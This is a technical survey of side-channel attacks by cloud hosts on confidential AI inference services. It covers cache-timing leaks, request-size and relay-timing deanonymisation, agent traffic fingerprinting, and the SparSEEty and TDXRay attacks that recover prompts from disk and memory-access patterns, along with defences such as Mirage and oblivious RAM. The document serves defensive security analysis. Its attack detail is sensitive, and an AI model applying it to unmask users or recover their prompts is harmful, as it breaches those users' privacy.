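1. Mirage counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, the first passes without delay.
2. If the customer quickly tries a second, Mirage begins to delay the responses to prompts with that opening.
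3. It estimates how long the first token would take without a cache hit and chooses a target near the slow end of that range.
4. It delays every token of the response by the same amount.

Suppose the first token is ready after 150 milliseconds, the others follow every 30 milliseconds, and the target is 418 milliseconds. Mirage delays every token by 268 milliseconds, so they leave at 418, 448, 478 and so on. If it delayed only the first token, nine tokens would be ready at 418 milliseconds and would leave together, and the burst would reveal the cache hit.

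With Mirage, the three attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and the first token of ordinary public requests took 55.2 milliseconds instead of 54.4. Separate caches, by comparison, increased the median time to the first token by about 45% on the DeepSeek model.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), published the same month, identifies a gap in this kind of defence. A cache hit also frees processing time for the requests queued behind it. In one test, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can place its own requests in the queue and time those instead. This defeated defences that disguise only the request with the hit, usually after a single guess. Mirage deliberately lets the GPU serve other requests during the delay, so it is probably vulnerable too. The attack may be difficult on large commercial services. *Isonomy*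 found no clear effect of one very long request on others at Anthropic or OpenAI, where requests from the same attacker may go to different machines.

### When the host watches the cache

Mirage's adversary differs from a host in several ways. It is another customer, who sees only responses to its own requests. Yan and Zhang assume that the hypervisor is secure, and they exclude attackers with privileged access and leaks through the number of tokens.

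**The host can time the first token of other people's requests instead of guessing repeatedly.** An ordinary user who sends one prompt with a sensitive opening does not trigger Mirage's delay, so the host can see whether that prompt hit the cache. If the service is public and shares its cache between customers, the host could also open an account and submit a document. If another user's long prompt soon gets an unusually fast first token, that prompt may begin with the same document. This attack is an inference from how the cache works, and nobody appears to have tested it. Many commercial services would prevent it by restricting each cache to one account, workspace or organisation.

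The delay must happen inside the guest, because otherwise the host can record the stream before the tokens are delayed. With the delay inside the guest, the host sees only the delayed records on the network, but it might still detect from other activity that the model has already begun its response.

Mirage delays every token equally, which preserves the intervals between tokens, so the bursts remain visible. The host can't read the response, but it can look for patterns from speculative decoding in those intervals. A customer learns little from the intervals in its own response because it can already read the text.

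In a guest with only one user, no other customer can probe the cache, so Mirage's original purpose no longer applies. The host can still learn from cache hits. A long prompt with a fast first token probably continues an earlier conversation or reuses a document, while one with a slow first token probably contains new text.

### Noise from other users

When a server processes many requests together, the duration of a response is a less reliable guide to its token count, because another user's long prompt can delay everyone's next token. *Time Will Tell* found a correlation of 0.37 between token count and duration on GPT-4o, compared with 0.987 on a local machine that handled one request at a time. Network delay to OpenAI varied by about 30%, but the time per token varied by more than a factor of two, even with extreme values excluded. Most of the noise therefore seemed to come from the server,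 so it would affect a host's measurements too.

An attacker can average out random noise if the same event happens often enough. The average of n measurements has an error of about σ/√n, where σ is the typical variation of a single measurement. To measure a difference d with an error of d/3, the attacker needs

n = (3σ / d)²

measurements. *Isonomy* found a variation of 100 to 190 milliseconds between requests sent together to Anthropic's service. With σ at 100 milliseconds, detecting a difference of 5 milliseconds takes 3,600 measurements. In a private guest with one user, where σ might be 5 milliseconds, it takes nine. Few people send similar prompts thousands of times, but many send nine.

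A busy guest protects its users less from the host than from an outside observer. To correct for changes in load, *Time Will Tell* sent its own requests to GPT-4o every minute and measured how fast the model was running. On one of the five test days, this improved the attack by six percentage points. A host can make the same correction without sending anything if users have separate connections. If all the responses leaving a guest pause for 60 milliseconds at the same moment, the server caused the delay, and the host can subtract it from each trace.

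## Request sizes, request rates and the identity of the user

A host that watches a guest for weeks sees thousands of requests. Together, their sizes, times and addresses can reveal information that no single response reveals.

### What the size of an upload reveals

A typed prompt usually arrives all at once, so the host learns the combined length of the prompt and the fixed text around it. The host can sometimes infer the task from this length. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the median encrypted request was 1,388 bytes for summaries, which include the text to summarise, but only 77.5 bytes for mathematics problems. Using upload traffic alone, a classifier chose the correct category out of six 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. But the benchmark has only ten prompts per category, and real users may paste a long contract into any kind of request.

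The host can sometimes match an attached file to a document it already has. Suppose the host holds copies of 10,000 public court filings, with sizes spread evenly between 100,000 and 5,000,000 bytes. It adds up the records of an upload, subtracts 22 bytes for each, and knows the file's size to within a 40-byte range, because the file name varies in length. The number of filings that fit by chance is

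10,000 × 40 / 4,900,000 ≈ 0.08

A match is therefore probably correct if the host has reason to expect one of these filings. If the user types a question of unknown length in the same message, the range might widen to 500 bytes, and about one wrong filing would also fit. The method fails for private documents because the host has no copies of them, and it is harder if the user's software compresses the file or sends only its text.

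### Conversations that grow with every turn

A language model retains nothing between requests, so something has to supply the earlier conversation each time. In WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on private messages inside confidential guests, the user's phone resends the history with every request. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that this lets the guest work without storing conversations. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of its own cloud AI system, likewise requires that no personal data remain after the response.

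Resending the history protects content but makes uploads grow in a predictable way. If Uₖ is the size of upload k, then

Uₖ₊₁ − Uₖ = rₖ + pₖ₊₁ + c

where rₖ is the length of the response to upload k, pₖ₊₁ the length of the new prompt, and c the fixed text around them. Suppose one upload has 2,100 bytes and the next 5,700, and c is 100. The response and the new prompt then have 3,500 bytes between them. If the host measured a response of 3,000 bytes, the new prompt has 500. If the service padded the response, the host still learns from the next upload that the real response had at most 3,500 bytes. A service that pads only its responses therefore leaks part of what the padding was supposed to hide.

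The host can use the same arithmetic to link requests that arrive over separate connections. An upload of 5,700 bytes could continue an earlier exchange of 2,100 bytes up and 3,000 down, with 600 bytes left for the new message. A sudden drop in upload size suggests a new conversation. On a busy service, many unrelated exchanges would match by chance.

### One working day at a law firm

Suppose a firm of twelve lawyers runs a private chatbot in a confidential guest, and the staff connect to it directly. The table shows what the host might record on one day.

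| What the host records | What follows from the record alone | What needs outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 46 requests from one address before noon, most under 2,000 bytes | People at that address mostly send short prompts | That the address is the firm's office, and who is working on which case |
| One 2.4-megabyte upload, then 14 requests in 50 minutes, each larger than the last | Someone sent a large file and probably had one long conversation afterwards | Which document it was |
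| 130 requests between 17:00 and 19:30, when 15 is normal | Use is almost nine times higher than usual | The reason, such as a court deadline |
| 38 requests after 22:00 from another address, each with 30,000 to 40,000 bytes | Someone is sending long texts, and their steady size suggests separate documents | Whose address it is |

The host can use other information to interpret some of a law firm's traffic. The host's billing records name the firm, and court calendars are often public. The host may also see that two law firms' virtual machines were busy on the same evening. If newspapers report a merger between the firms' clients the next morning, the merger is a plausible explanation for the activity. However, many law firms are busy at the end of a quarter, so the overlap could be a coincidence.

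The gaps between requests help distinguish people from programs. Someone who has just received 500 words needs a minute or two to read them, so a new request after half a second probably came from software. Automatic requests can also reveal events outside the chatbot. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review of Google's private AI service by the security company NCC Group, gives the example of a phone that requests a summary whenever an email or call arrives, so the time of the request reveals when the email or call came in.

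### How agents expose what they are doing

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as web search or other models. A single request can trigger dozens of calls, with pauses that depend on the tool.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested whether an observer between the user and the service can tell which agent someone is using. Their attack, AgentPrint, targets GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people customise with their own instructions and tools. It works as follows:

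1. The researchers asked each of 50 popular GPTs to describe its functions and to write prompts that would trigger them. They edited the results into 150 prompts per GPT.
2. An automated browser sent the prompts while another program recorded the encrypted traffic. This produced 7,311 usable traces.
3. They cut each trace into 1,800 equal slices of time and counted the packets and bytes in each direction for every slice.
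4. A neural network learned to name the GPT from these counts.

The network reached an average F1 score of 0.866. The traffic pattern often reveals which tool is in use. An image generator, for example, writes a short description, pauses, then delivers one large burst of data. GPTs that mostly produced plain text were the hardest to tell apart.

The 0.866 score was based on everything the user's browser loaded, including images from other websites, which the host of an AI service would not see. The score was 0.824 with only the traffic between the browser and ChatGPT, and 0.812 when that data also included GPTs outside the 50. These lower scores are a better guide to what a host could do. The researchers made the task easier by choosing only GPTs with special capabilities and excluding short text-only conversations, but they also made it harder by giving similar GPTs identical prompts.

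AgentPrint then predicts the user's occupation from the GPTs they use over time. It compares each GPT's functions with the work activities listed in O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and ranks 12 broad occupational groups. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, the right group was among the top three 73.9% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% if the groups were equally common. Across all 923 occupations, the figure was 58.9%. For 49 real people it was 69.1%, but that test used the GPTs they said they preferred. Nobody has yet shown the whole attack working on the recorded traffic of real users. A host would also have to follow one person across many agents, which is possible if the agents all run in its guests and the person keeps the same address.

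### Teams of agents

Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and medical reasoning, with 15 tasks of each kind. All the agents used the same small Llama model, so differences between models could not reveal the task. The agents either all messaged each other directly (a graph) or sent messages through a central planner (a star). The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model, but not these messages.

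| What the classifier could use | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Traffic of one agent only | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Timing and order of traffic, without sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a top accuracy of 90.7% and 2,838 runs, while its main text reports the figures above and 3,970 runs.) The attacker also needs to know how the team is organised. A classifier trained on one arrangement and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time, compared with 83% when the arrangement stayed the same.

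The last row of the table shows why padding alone would not hide an agent's task. Suppose every message is padded to 16,000 bytes. A coding agent asks the model for a change, waits 40 seconds for its tests to run, and repeats this six times. A research agent sends eight searches at once and then writes one long report. The host can't tell one message from another by size, but it can still count the messages and time the pauses. To hide the workflow, the service would also have to change the timing and number of messages.

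Pouryousef and colleagues removed sizes from the classifier's input but did not pad the traffic, so the 54% and 58.7% figures are not a direct test of padding. Some of the remaining features may still depend on size, because a longer message takes more packets.

How much of a workflow the host can observe depends on where its parts run. If the agents, the model and the tools all share one guest, their messages stay in private memory, and only the user's request and the result cross the network. If an agent calls outside services, the host sees each call and its destination address. It can usually read the service's name too, because the first message of a TLS connection contains the name in plaintext unless both sides support a newer extension that encrypts it.

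In WhatsApp's Private Processing, Meta can read the model's search queries. When a response requires current information, the model sends a query in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits these queries to 100 characters each and five per prompt, does not attach the user's identity, and lets users switch the feature off.

### How a relay separates the user from the request

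On a direct connection, the host sees the user's internet address. An internet provider can link that address to a subscriber, and an employer's address narrows the user down to its staff. The large private AI services therefore put a relay, which is another company's server, between their machines and the user.

Oblivious HTTP is a standard way to do this:

1. The user's device encrypts the request with the public key of a gateway, the server where requests enter the AI company's network.
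2. The device sends the encrypted request to the relay.
3. The relay removes the device's address and forwards the request to the gateway.
4. The gateway decrypts it and passes it on. The response returns the same way.

According to http.dev's *Oblivious HTTP*, neither the relay nor the gateway then holds both pieces of information. This requires that they belong to organisations that don't share what they know. A confidential service also uses the inner layer of encryption described earlier, which the gateway cannot remove.

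| Party | User's address | Text of the request | Size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gateway | No | No, because of the inner layer | Yes |
| Host | No | No | Yes |
| Guest | No | Yes, including any name in it | Yes |

The service still needs to know that a request comes from a legitimate user, and it can use blind signatures for this. The user's device makes a random token and scrambles it. The service checks the user's account or device and signs the scrambled token. The device then unscrambles the token in a way that keeps the signature valid. When the token comes back with a request, the service can verify its signature but cannot tell whose token it was.

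### What Apple, Google and Meta do about metadata

All three companies use both relays and blinded tokens or similar credentials. They differ in who the host is and in how they treat size and timing.

| Service | Relay | Size and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | An outside company | Apple's announcement of its expansion discusses side channels but not the size or timing of traffic |
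| Google Private AI Compute | Cloudflare and Fastly | No padding, so request and response lengths are visible; Google acknowledges timing attacks |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Fastly | Meta promises to hide traffic size between certain internal services, but not between the phone and the guest |

Apple originally ran its service only on its own hardware. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the service now also runs on Google Cloud, on Intel TDX processors with Nvidia GPUs, which makes Google the host there. Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to protect against side channels. It also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software. This limits what a Google employee could secretly record on the machine, but a network switch outside it could still log the size and time of every message.

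Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it follows the published protocol, with some deviations. A device first obtains a long-lasting token, then uses it to fetch a batch of one-time tokens, one for each request. Each one-time token contains a hash of the long-lasting token and a random value. Only the server that processes the request receives all three, which lets it work out which requests came from the same device, but not whose device it is. The researchers could use the same one-time token two to five times before it stopped working.

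Google owns the machines behind Private AI Compute, so it is both the operator and the host. Anderson and colleagues found that the lack of padding leaks little by itself, but they recommend padding for especially sensitive uses.

Meta is also its own host. Its relay hides the user's address while the system chooses a guest, but for some features the phone then connects directly to that guest, which may reveal the address to Meta. Meta relies on the random choice of guest to stop anyone from steering a particular user to a compromised machine. The random choice does not hide who is sending requests, how large they are or when they arrive.

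A service could also identify a user by giving them an encryption key that nobody else had, because every request encrypted with that key would be recognisable. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), who reviewed Private Processing for the security company Trail of Bits, list replacing the keys for either the relay system or the credentials as a way to unmask users. Meta's paper describes a defence in which Fastly distributes the keys, so that Meta cannot give a special one to a chosen user. Fastly is also the relay between users and Meta, according to NCC Group's (2025) separate review of WhatsApp's message summaries.

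### Matching both sides of a relay

A relay removes the address but passes on the size and, after a short delay, the timing. Someone who can see both sides may be able to match them. If the relay forwards λ requests a second, its delay varies by Δ seconds, and a fraction q of requests have nearly the same size as the target, then the number of other requests that fit is about

λ × Δ × q

At 2,000 requests a second, with a delay that varies by 50 milliseconds, about 100 other requests match the target's timing. If 1% of requests are the same size as the target, about one of those 100 also matches its size. If the target is a 2.4-megabyte upload and only one request in 100,000 is similar in size, an average of 0.001 other requests match both, so a match is almost certainly correct. Heavy traffic therefore hides requests of common sizes much better than unusual ones.

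The host sees only one side of the relay, so to identify users it needs help from the relay or from someone who watches the users' connections, such as an internet provider. Anderson and colleagues consider cooperation between Google and a relay company unlikely, because it would break their contract and damage both companies' reputations. They see a court order as the most realistic route, and expect that Google's planned attestation would make even that detectable. Attestation would reveal software altered to copy users' prompts, but not two companies comparing their logs of sizes and times, because that requires no change to the guest.

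**Google may be able to identify a user without the relay's help.** Before each new prompt, the device contacts a Google server that checks its certificate and signs a token. That server knows which device is asking. Shortly afterwards, an anonymous request reaches the AI service. If only one device asked for a token in that period, Google can tell who sent the request. Anderson and colleagues add that someone who regularly uploads large documents could become recognisable over time. They rate the risk as medium and the attack as hard to carry out. But they call timing attacks "the most prominent risk to the privacy of users" in the system, partly because a lone insider could attempt one with little chance of detection.

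Google replies that the system's many users add enough noise to prevent such matching. It states in a technical brief that its infrastructure serves its most advanced models at millions of queries per second, but that number covers the whole infrastructure. The difficulty of matching depends on how many devices request a token from Private AI Compute within the same few seconds.

An attacker who can recognise requests from the same person can quickly narrow down a large group of possible senders. Suppose one million devices use the service, and 200 of them ask for a token in the few seconds before an unusually large upload, so the sender is one of those 200. The next day a similar upload arrives, again with 200 candidates. If people use the service independently of each other, each of the other 199 devices from the first day has a 0.02% chance of appearing again, so on average only 0.04 wrong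 candidates remain.

Google requires a new token exchange for each prompt, partly so that nobody can link a user's prompts to each other, but this creates a timestamp for every prompt. Apple's devices fetch tokens through the relay in batches ahead of time, so an observer who sees a fetch learns much less about when a request is made. Dittmar and colleagues did not test timing attacks, so this advantage is inferred from the design.

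### A guest with one customer

A relay hides a user among the other users of the same service. Only twelve lawyers and their assistants use the law firm's guest, and the host knows the firm from its billing records. With a relay, the host would no longer see that the late-night requests came from someone's home, but it would still see 38 long requests after 22:00. If it knew that only one lawyer was working on an urgent case, it could guess who sent them. When a guest has a single user, a relay can hide that person's location but not their identity.

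The firm could also do this without an outside company, by routing all its staff's connections through a server in its own office. The host would then see only that server's address. The firm would learn which employees used the chatbot and when, but it may know that already.

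## Patterns in disk reads, GPU transfers and memory accesses

A relay changes what the host sees on the network, but the host also carries out the guest's disk requests. The sequence of these requests is the block I/O trace. (I/O stands for input and output, and disks transfer data in fixed-size blocks. The smallest unit of address, the sector, has 512 bytes here.)

Suppose the guest reads part of a file. The host learns the following without decrypting anything.

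| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of request | Read |
| Starting sector | 2,048,000 |
| Length | 131,072 bytes, or 256 sectors |
| Time | When the request arrived, by the host's clock |
| Shared buffer | The address in the bounce buffer where the guest expects the data |

The trace shows the host what the guest fetched from disk, which may be less or more than its programs used. Linux keeps recently read data in spare memory, called the page cache, so reading the same data again often causes no disk request. When a program reads a file in order, Linux also reads ahead and may fetch data the program never uses.

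### Why disk encryption leaves the locations visible

LUKS uses dm-crypt, a part of the Linux kernel that encrypts each disk sector separately and keeps the sectors in the same relative positions. If a file occupies 4,000 neighbouring sectors before encryption, so does its ciphertext. The host can't decrypt these sectors, but it can see when the guest reads the same ones again.

Another kernel component, dm-verity, lets the guest detect tampering on a read-only disk. It stores a hash of every 4,096-byte block, then hashes of the blocks that contain those hashes, and so on up to a single root hash. The operator can put the root hash in the kernel command line, which attestation covers. The guest checks each block against these hashes as it reads. The check doesn't encrypt the data or change its location, and reading the hashes produces extra requests that the host can also see.

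An operator can use both, which prevents the host from reading the disk or changing it unnoticed. The host still receives the sector and length of every request, because it needs them to find the data.

### What inference does to a disk

Researchers have demonstrated an attack that uses disk reads made while a model's weights load. The other cases in this section are inferred from how servers and disks work.

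**Weights.** An 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB. The guest reads it mostly in order when the service starts, so the host learns when the service restarted and roughly how large the model is. The host learns nothing about prompts from these reads, because they happen before any prompt arrives.

Disk reads can depend on the input if the model is too large for the guest's memory and the server fetches weights while it responds. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few. If a layer uses 8 of 128 experts, there are about 1.4 trillion possible combinations, so the choice could carry up to 40 bits. About 17 bits are enough to identify a token. The real figure would be much lower than 40, because the model uses some experts far more often than others and the page cache would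 hold those. Jo and colleagues mention expert selection among several optimisations whose behaviour depends on the input.

**Adapters.** A small adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model might take up 17 MB. Suppose the law firm from the earlier example has one adapter for contracts and one for litigation, and the server loads whichever it needs. Each adapter occupies its own disk sectors, so a host that has worked out which sectors belong to which adapter can tell what kind of work a request involves. If both adapters stay in memory, the host sees no more disk reads for them after they are first loaded.

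**Logs.** A server that saves conversations writes more data for longer ones. File systems typically allocate space in blocks of 4,096 bytes, so a 600-byte entry usually changes one block and a 60,000-byte entry about 15. The number of changed blocks could reveal a conversation's approximate length even if the service pads its network messages. Linux often delays writes for up to half a minute, which mixes several conversations, but databases usually force each entry to disk immediately so that a crash can't destroy it.

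**Cached context.** The keys and values that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters stores take 131,072 bytes per token, so a conversation of 3,000 tokens occupies 393 MB. If the server moves this cache to disk while the user is away, the host can divide the size of the write by 131,072 to get the number of tokens. When the user returns, the guest reads the same sectors back, so the host can link the two visits even if the user came through a relay both times.

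The cache must also be encrypted. Jo and colleagues list an earlier attack in which an untrusted host read cached keys and values directly and reconstructed the user's prompt from them.

### Two questions to a document-search assistant

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. Suppose the law firm's assistant has 40 million passages from court decisions and the firm's own files. Each passage has an embedding of 1,024 bytes, and the index sorts the embeddings into 10,000 groups of 4,000 whose passages have similar meanings. Each group takes up 4,096,000 bytes, or 8,000 sectors. The whole index takes up 41 GB, more than the guest's memory can hold.

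For each question, the assistant computes an embedding, picks the two groups closest in meaning, and reads them from disk. If the index has its own virtual disk, group k starts at sector 8,000k.

| Question | Groups searched | Starting sectors the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| Can a tenant end a lease early? | 1,204 and 7,310 | 9,632,000 and 58,480,000 |
| Is an email enough to accept a job offer? | 388 and 5,021 | 3,104,000 and 40,168,000 |
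| How much notice must a landlord give? | 1,204 and 2,950 | 23,600,000 |

Answering the first two questions requires reads from entirely different parts of the index. The third question needs two groups, but one of them, group 1,204, is still in the page cache from the first question, so the host sees only one read. If someone asked the third question a day later, after other data had displaced that group from the cache, the host would see both reads and could tell that the question resembled the first.

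The host still doesn't know that group 1,204 is about leases. If the service is open to the public, the host can submit its own questions and note which sectors the guest reads. If the operator distributes a ready-made index of public documents, the host can look up the group in its own copy. If the index is private and the host has no account, it learns only whether questions are alike, unless outside events suggest a subject.

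After the search, the assistant also has to fetch the text of the best passages. These reads are more specific than the reads of groups, because they point to particular documents.

In many systems the index isn't on the guest's disk. Forough and colleagues depict a typical AI agent with its core inside the protected boundary and its search backend and external storage outside it, or only partly covered. If the host runs that backend on an ordinary machine, it can read the queries and documents directly, without analysing disk sector reads.

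### From disk reads to prompts

In August 2026, Jo and colleagues published SparSEEty, an attack on a TDX guest that starts from disk activity and recovers the text of prompts and responses. It works on servers that skip part of the model's computation to save time.

The skipped parts are neurons, small units inside a layer that each produce one number per token. In some models that number is usually zero. The weights that would pass a zero on to the next step contribute nothing, so PowerInfer, the server the researchers attacked, runs faster by not reading them. In the models of this kind that they profiled, the average neuron was active for 1.5% to 26% of tokens.

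Skipping inactive neurons makes memory accesses depend on the text. In most of the models tested, one neuron's weights fill two memory pages, or 8,192 bytes. The host can't read the guest's pages, but it manages them and can arrange to be notified when the guest accesses a particular one. It can therefore tell whether a neuron was active for the current token.

SparSEEty uses disk reads to help locate neurons' weights in the guest's private memory. The host has its own copy of the public model, so it can find a neuron's weights in the model file, but it doesn't know where the guest will load them. The researchers recognised the relevant weights in the block I/O trace while the guest was loading them, and used page activity to see where they ended up. After that, the attack relied on page accesses alone, so SparSEEty provides no evidence that disk reads by themselves reveal prompts.

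Each token produces a pattern of active and inactive neurons. Fifteen neurons have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns, barely enough to give each token in a 32,000-token vocabulary its own, and in practice different tokens often share a pattern. The attacker resolves most of these ties by using a copy of the model to estimate how likely each token is after the text recovered so far, then choosing the most likely token that fits the pattern.

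Jo and colleagues tested five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of prompts, including medical and legal texts. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to score above 0.95 for both prompts and responses on every model and prompt set. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a user would probably not notice.

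These scores are far higher than any published for network traffic, but recovered text with a high BLEU score can still contain an important mistake. In one example with 40 neurons, the attack recovered a question and its answer correctly except that "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001".

The results apply to a fairly narrow set of services. If a server computes every neuron, it reads the same weights for every token, so the pattern never changes. Two of the five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, don't naturally produce many zeros, so the researchers made the server discard the weaker half of the neurons' outputs. The attacker also needs the weights of the base model.

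Within that set, partial secrecy helped less than one might expect:

| Arrangement | Four of the models | OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|
| Private adapter unknown to the attacker | At least 0.98 with 200 neurons | 0.91 with 400 neurons |
| Busiest half of the neurons on a GPU, out of the attacker's view | 1.0 with 50 neurons on three models, 0.90 with 400 on one | 0.03 with 400 neurons |

OPT-6.7b is the exception because its most informative neurons are also its most active, so moving them to the GPU removed nearly everything the attack could use.

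The simplest defence is to stop skipping neurons, but that can mean giving up as much as a twofold speedup. Jo and colleagues explain that disk encryption alone doesn't help, because the encrypted file has the same layout as the public one. An operator could shuffle the neurons' weights within the file before encrypting it, to hide which neuron is where. But the shuffled order stays the same between requests, so a host with an account could learn it by sending its own prompts. Keeping the model secret also gives limited protection, since other attacks can identify a public model from its behaviour. Their most thorough proposal is to keep changing the access pattern with oblivious RAM, which is explained at the end of this section.

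### Encrypted transfers to and from the GPU

SparSEEty targets inference that runs at least partly on CPUs. When a model runs on a confidential GPU, the host can't observe the model's neurons, but data must still pass between the guest and the GPU through memory that the host can read.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined this path on Nvidia's H100, with the GPU attached to confidential guests on AMD processors. The guest and the GPU agree on keys at start-up, and the sender encrypts data before placing it in a shared staging buffer. The researchers found six kinds of data path, with different protections. Commands to the GPU's control processor had encrypted contents, but most of their metadata was unencrypted, so a host could follow the status of each command. Timing also revealed something about size, since transfers of 8 to 256 bytes to or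 from the control processor all took about equally long, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

Gu and colleagues could not establish how well the most important path, through CUDA, is protected. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running computations on its GPUs. It handles the model's weights and the users' data, and its main parts are closed-source. They recovered no prompts or responses. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the metadata and making transfers take constant time.

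Measurements on Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs give a better idea of what crosses the boundary during inference. They come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a study by the company Confidential.ai that tested speed and not security. The GPU driver in the TDX guest used its own shared buffers instead of the kernel's bounce buffer, and encrypted the data that went through them. When the researchers moved about 8.4 GiB from the GPU to the guest, the guest decrypted it in 17,505 pieces of about 517,000 bytes each.

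A host that watched these buffers fill could probably estimate the size of any large transfer by counting the pieces. A 16 GB model, for example, would need about 31,000 pieces.

Small transfers may be more revealing. Once a model is loaded, its weights and cached context stay on the GPU, so very little crosses the boundary at each step, but the GPU must still send the newly chosen tokens back to the guest. If a service waits for the complete response and sends it as one padded message, the host sees a single burst of uninformative size on the network. In the shared buffers, however, it might see 300 small transfers at regular intervals and conclude that the model took 300 steps. If the GPU is working on 64 responses at once, one transfer could carry the tokens for all of them, which would make it hard for the host to tell how long each response was.

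This is an inference, and no published attack seems to have recovered prompts or responses from a confidential GPU's shared buffers. To limit side channels, Nvidia restricts precise GPU timers and switches off detailed profiling in confidential mode. Those restrictions affect software that uses the GPU, so they wouldn't stop the host from timing changes in shared memory with its own clock.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* describes the closest published attack, in which another customer on the same machine estimates the length of a model's responses from delays in main memory. When the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, the attack ranked responses by length with a correlation of 0.99. When the model could end its responses naturally, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. On three larger models, the attack completed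 in only six of nine fresh runs.

That attack works only if the model keeps writing data from the GPU to main memory, typically because the model doesn't fit on the GPU. Transfers through a bounce buffer gave no usable signal in the study, and neither did a vLLM server that moved cached context out of the GPU in short bursts. The tested GPUs weren't in confidential mode, which sends all transfers through encrypted buffers, so the attack probably wouldn't work in that mode without changes.

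Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep weights and cached context on the GPU because the encrypted path is slow. Doing so also leaves the host less to observe. In the longer term, TDISP could remove the shared buffers, though the host might still be able to measure how much data crosses the link.

### Watching private memory

Packets, disk requests and GPU transfers all leave the guest's private memory, and the host handles them or the buffers they pass through. Reads and writes within private memory don't involve a device, so the host has to probe for them. It can make pages temporarily unavailable and see when the guest tries to access them, or measure which data the guest has left in the processor's cache. SparSEEty uses such probing in its later stages, and TDXRay, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, relies on it entirely.

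TDXRay reads prompts during tokenization. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in a table in memory, and the entry for each piece stays at the same address until the program restarts. A host that knows these addresses can follow the lookups and read the prompt piece by piece. Page accesses alone aren't precise enough, because the table for Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens on 2,175 pages, or about 59 per page. TDXRay therefore combines them with cache measurements, which distinguish units of 64 bytes.

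The host first has to find the table's addresses by sending its own prompts, which took about six hours in an unoptimised version. It needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights. After finding the addresses, the host needs to observe each user's prompt only once.

Hornetz and colleagues tested 500 short questions and 500 invented personal profiles on two small models:

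| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with all credit-card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the social security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Similarity is based on character edits. A language model separated the question prompts from leftover fragments, while the researchers searched the raw output for the exact details in the profiles. Tokenization under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, short enough that most users would not notice.

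The test conditions favoured the attack. The guest had a single processor core and ran llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, and the accuracy figures assume that the host had already located the table. A busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once might mix their lookups. But moving the model to a GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because tokenization usually stays on the main processor.

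The attack uses no network traffic, so it would work equally well against a service that padded every message and sent them at fixed times. Conversely, a tokenizer that resists TDXRay does not hide record sizes.

### How Intel and AMD replied

The researchers notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel replied in April 2026 that software in the guest can prevent the leak, and referred developers to its guidance on resisting side channels.

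AMD reviewed the paper for effects on its own processors and replied in May. It considers the techniques to be already known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, and sees no new vulnerability in its products. It repeats the advice to developers from its other notices. AMD doesn't claim in the reply that guests on its processors are safe from this kind of attack. The researchers tested only Intel machines, but they note that a hypervisor can also monitor page accesses on SEV-SNP.

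Both companies are right that software can close this leak, and Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer table that does. But standard tokenizers look up text in ordinary hash tables, which are fast because they go straight to the entry they need. An operator who installs a common inference server gets the vulnerable version unless someone has replaced that part. The researchers also want hardware changes, such as a way for guests to forbid the host from blocking their pages, since many guests don't need the host to do this.

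### Oblivious RAM and its cost

The most obvious way to hide which table entry a program needs is to read every entry each time. An observer then sees the same accesses whichever entry the program needs, but this is slow for a table with a hundred thousand entries.

Oblivious RAM achieves nearly the same secrecy with far fewer reads, by moving data around after every access. In a common design called Path ORAM, the data sits in encrypted blocks arranged as a tree, and each block belongs to a randomly chosen path from the root to a leaf. An access works like this:

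1. The guest looks up the block's current path in a private list.
2. It reads every block on that path and keeps the one it needs.
3. It assigns that block to a new random path.
4. It encrypts everything again and writes the path back, moving blocks where necessary.

The host sees the guest read and rewrite one random path. If the guest accesses the same block again, it reads a different random path, so the host can't tell a repeated access from a new one.

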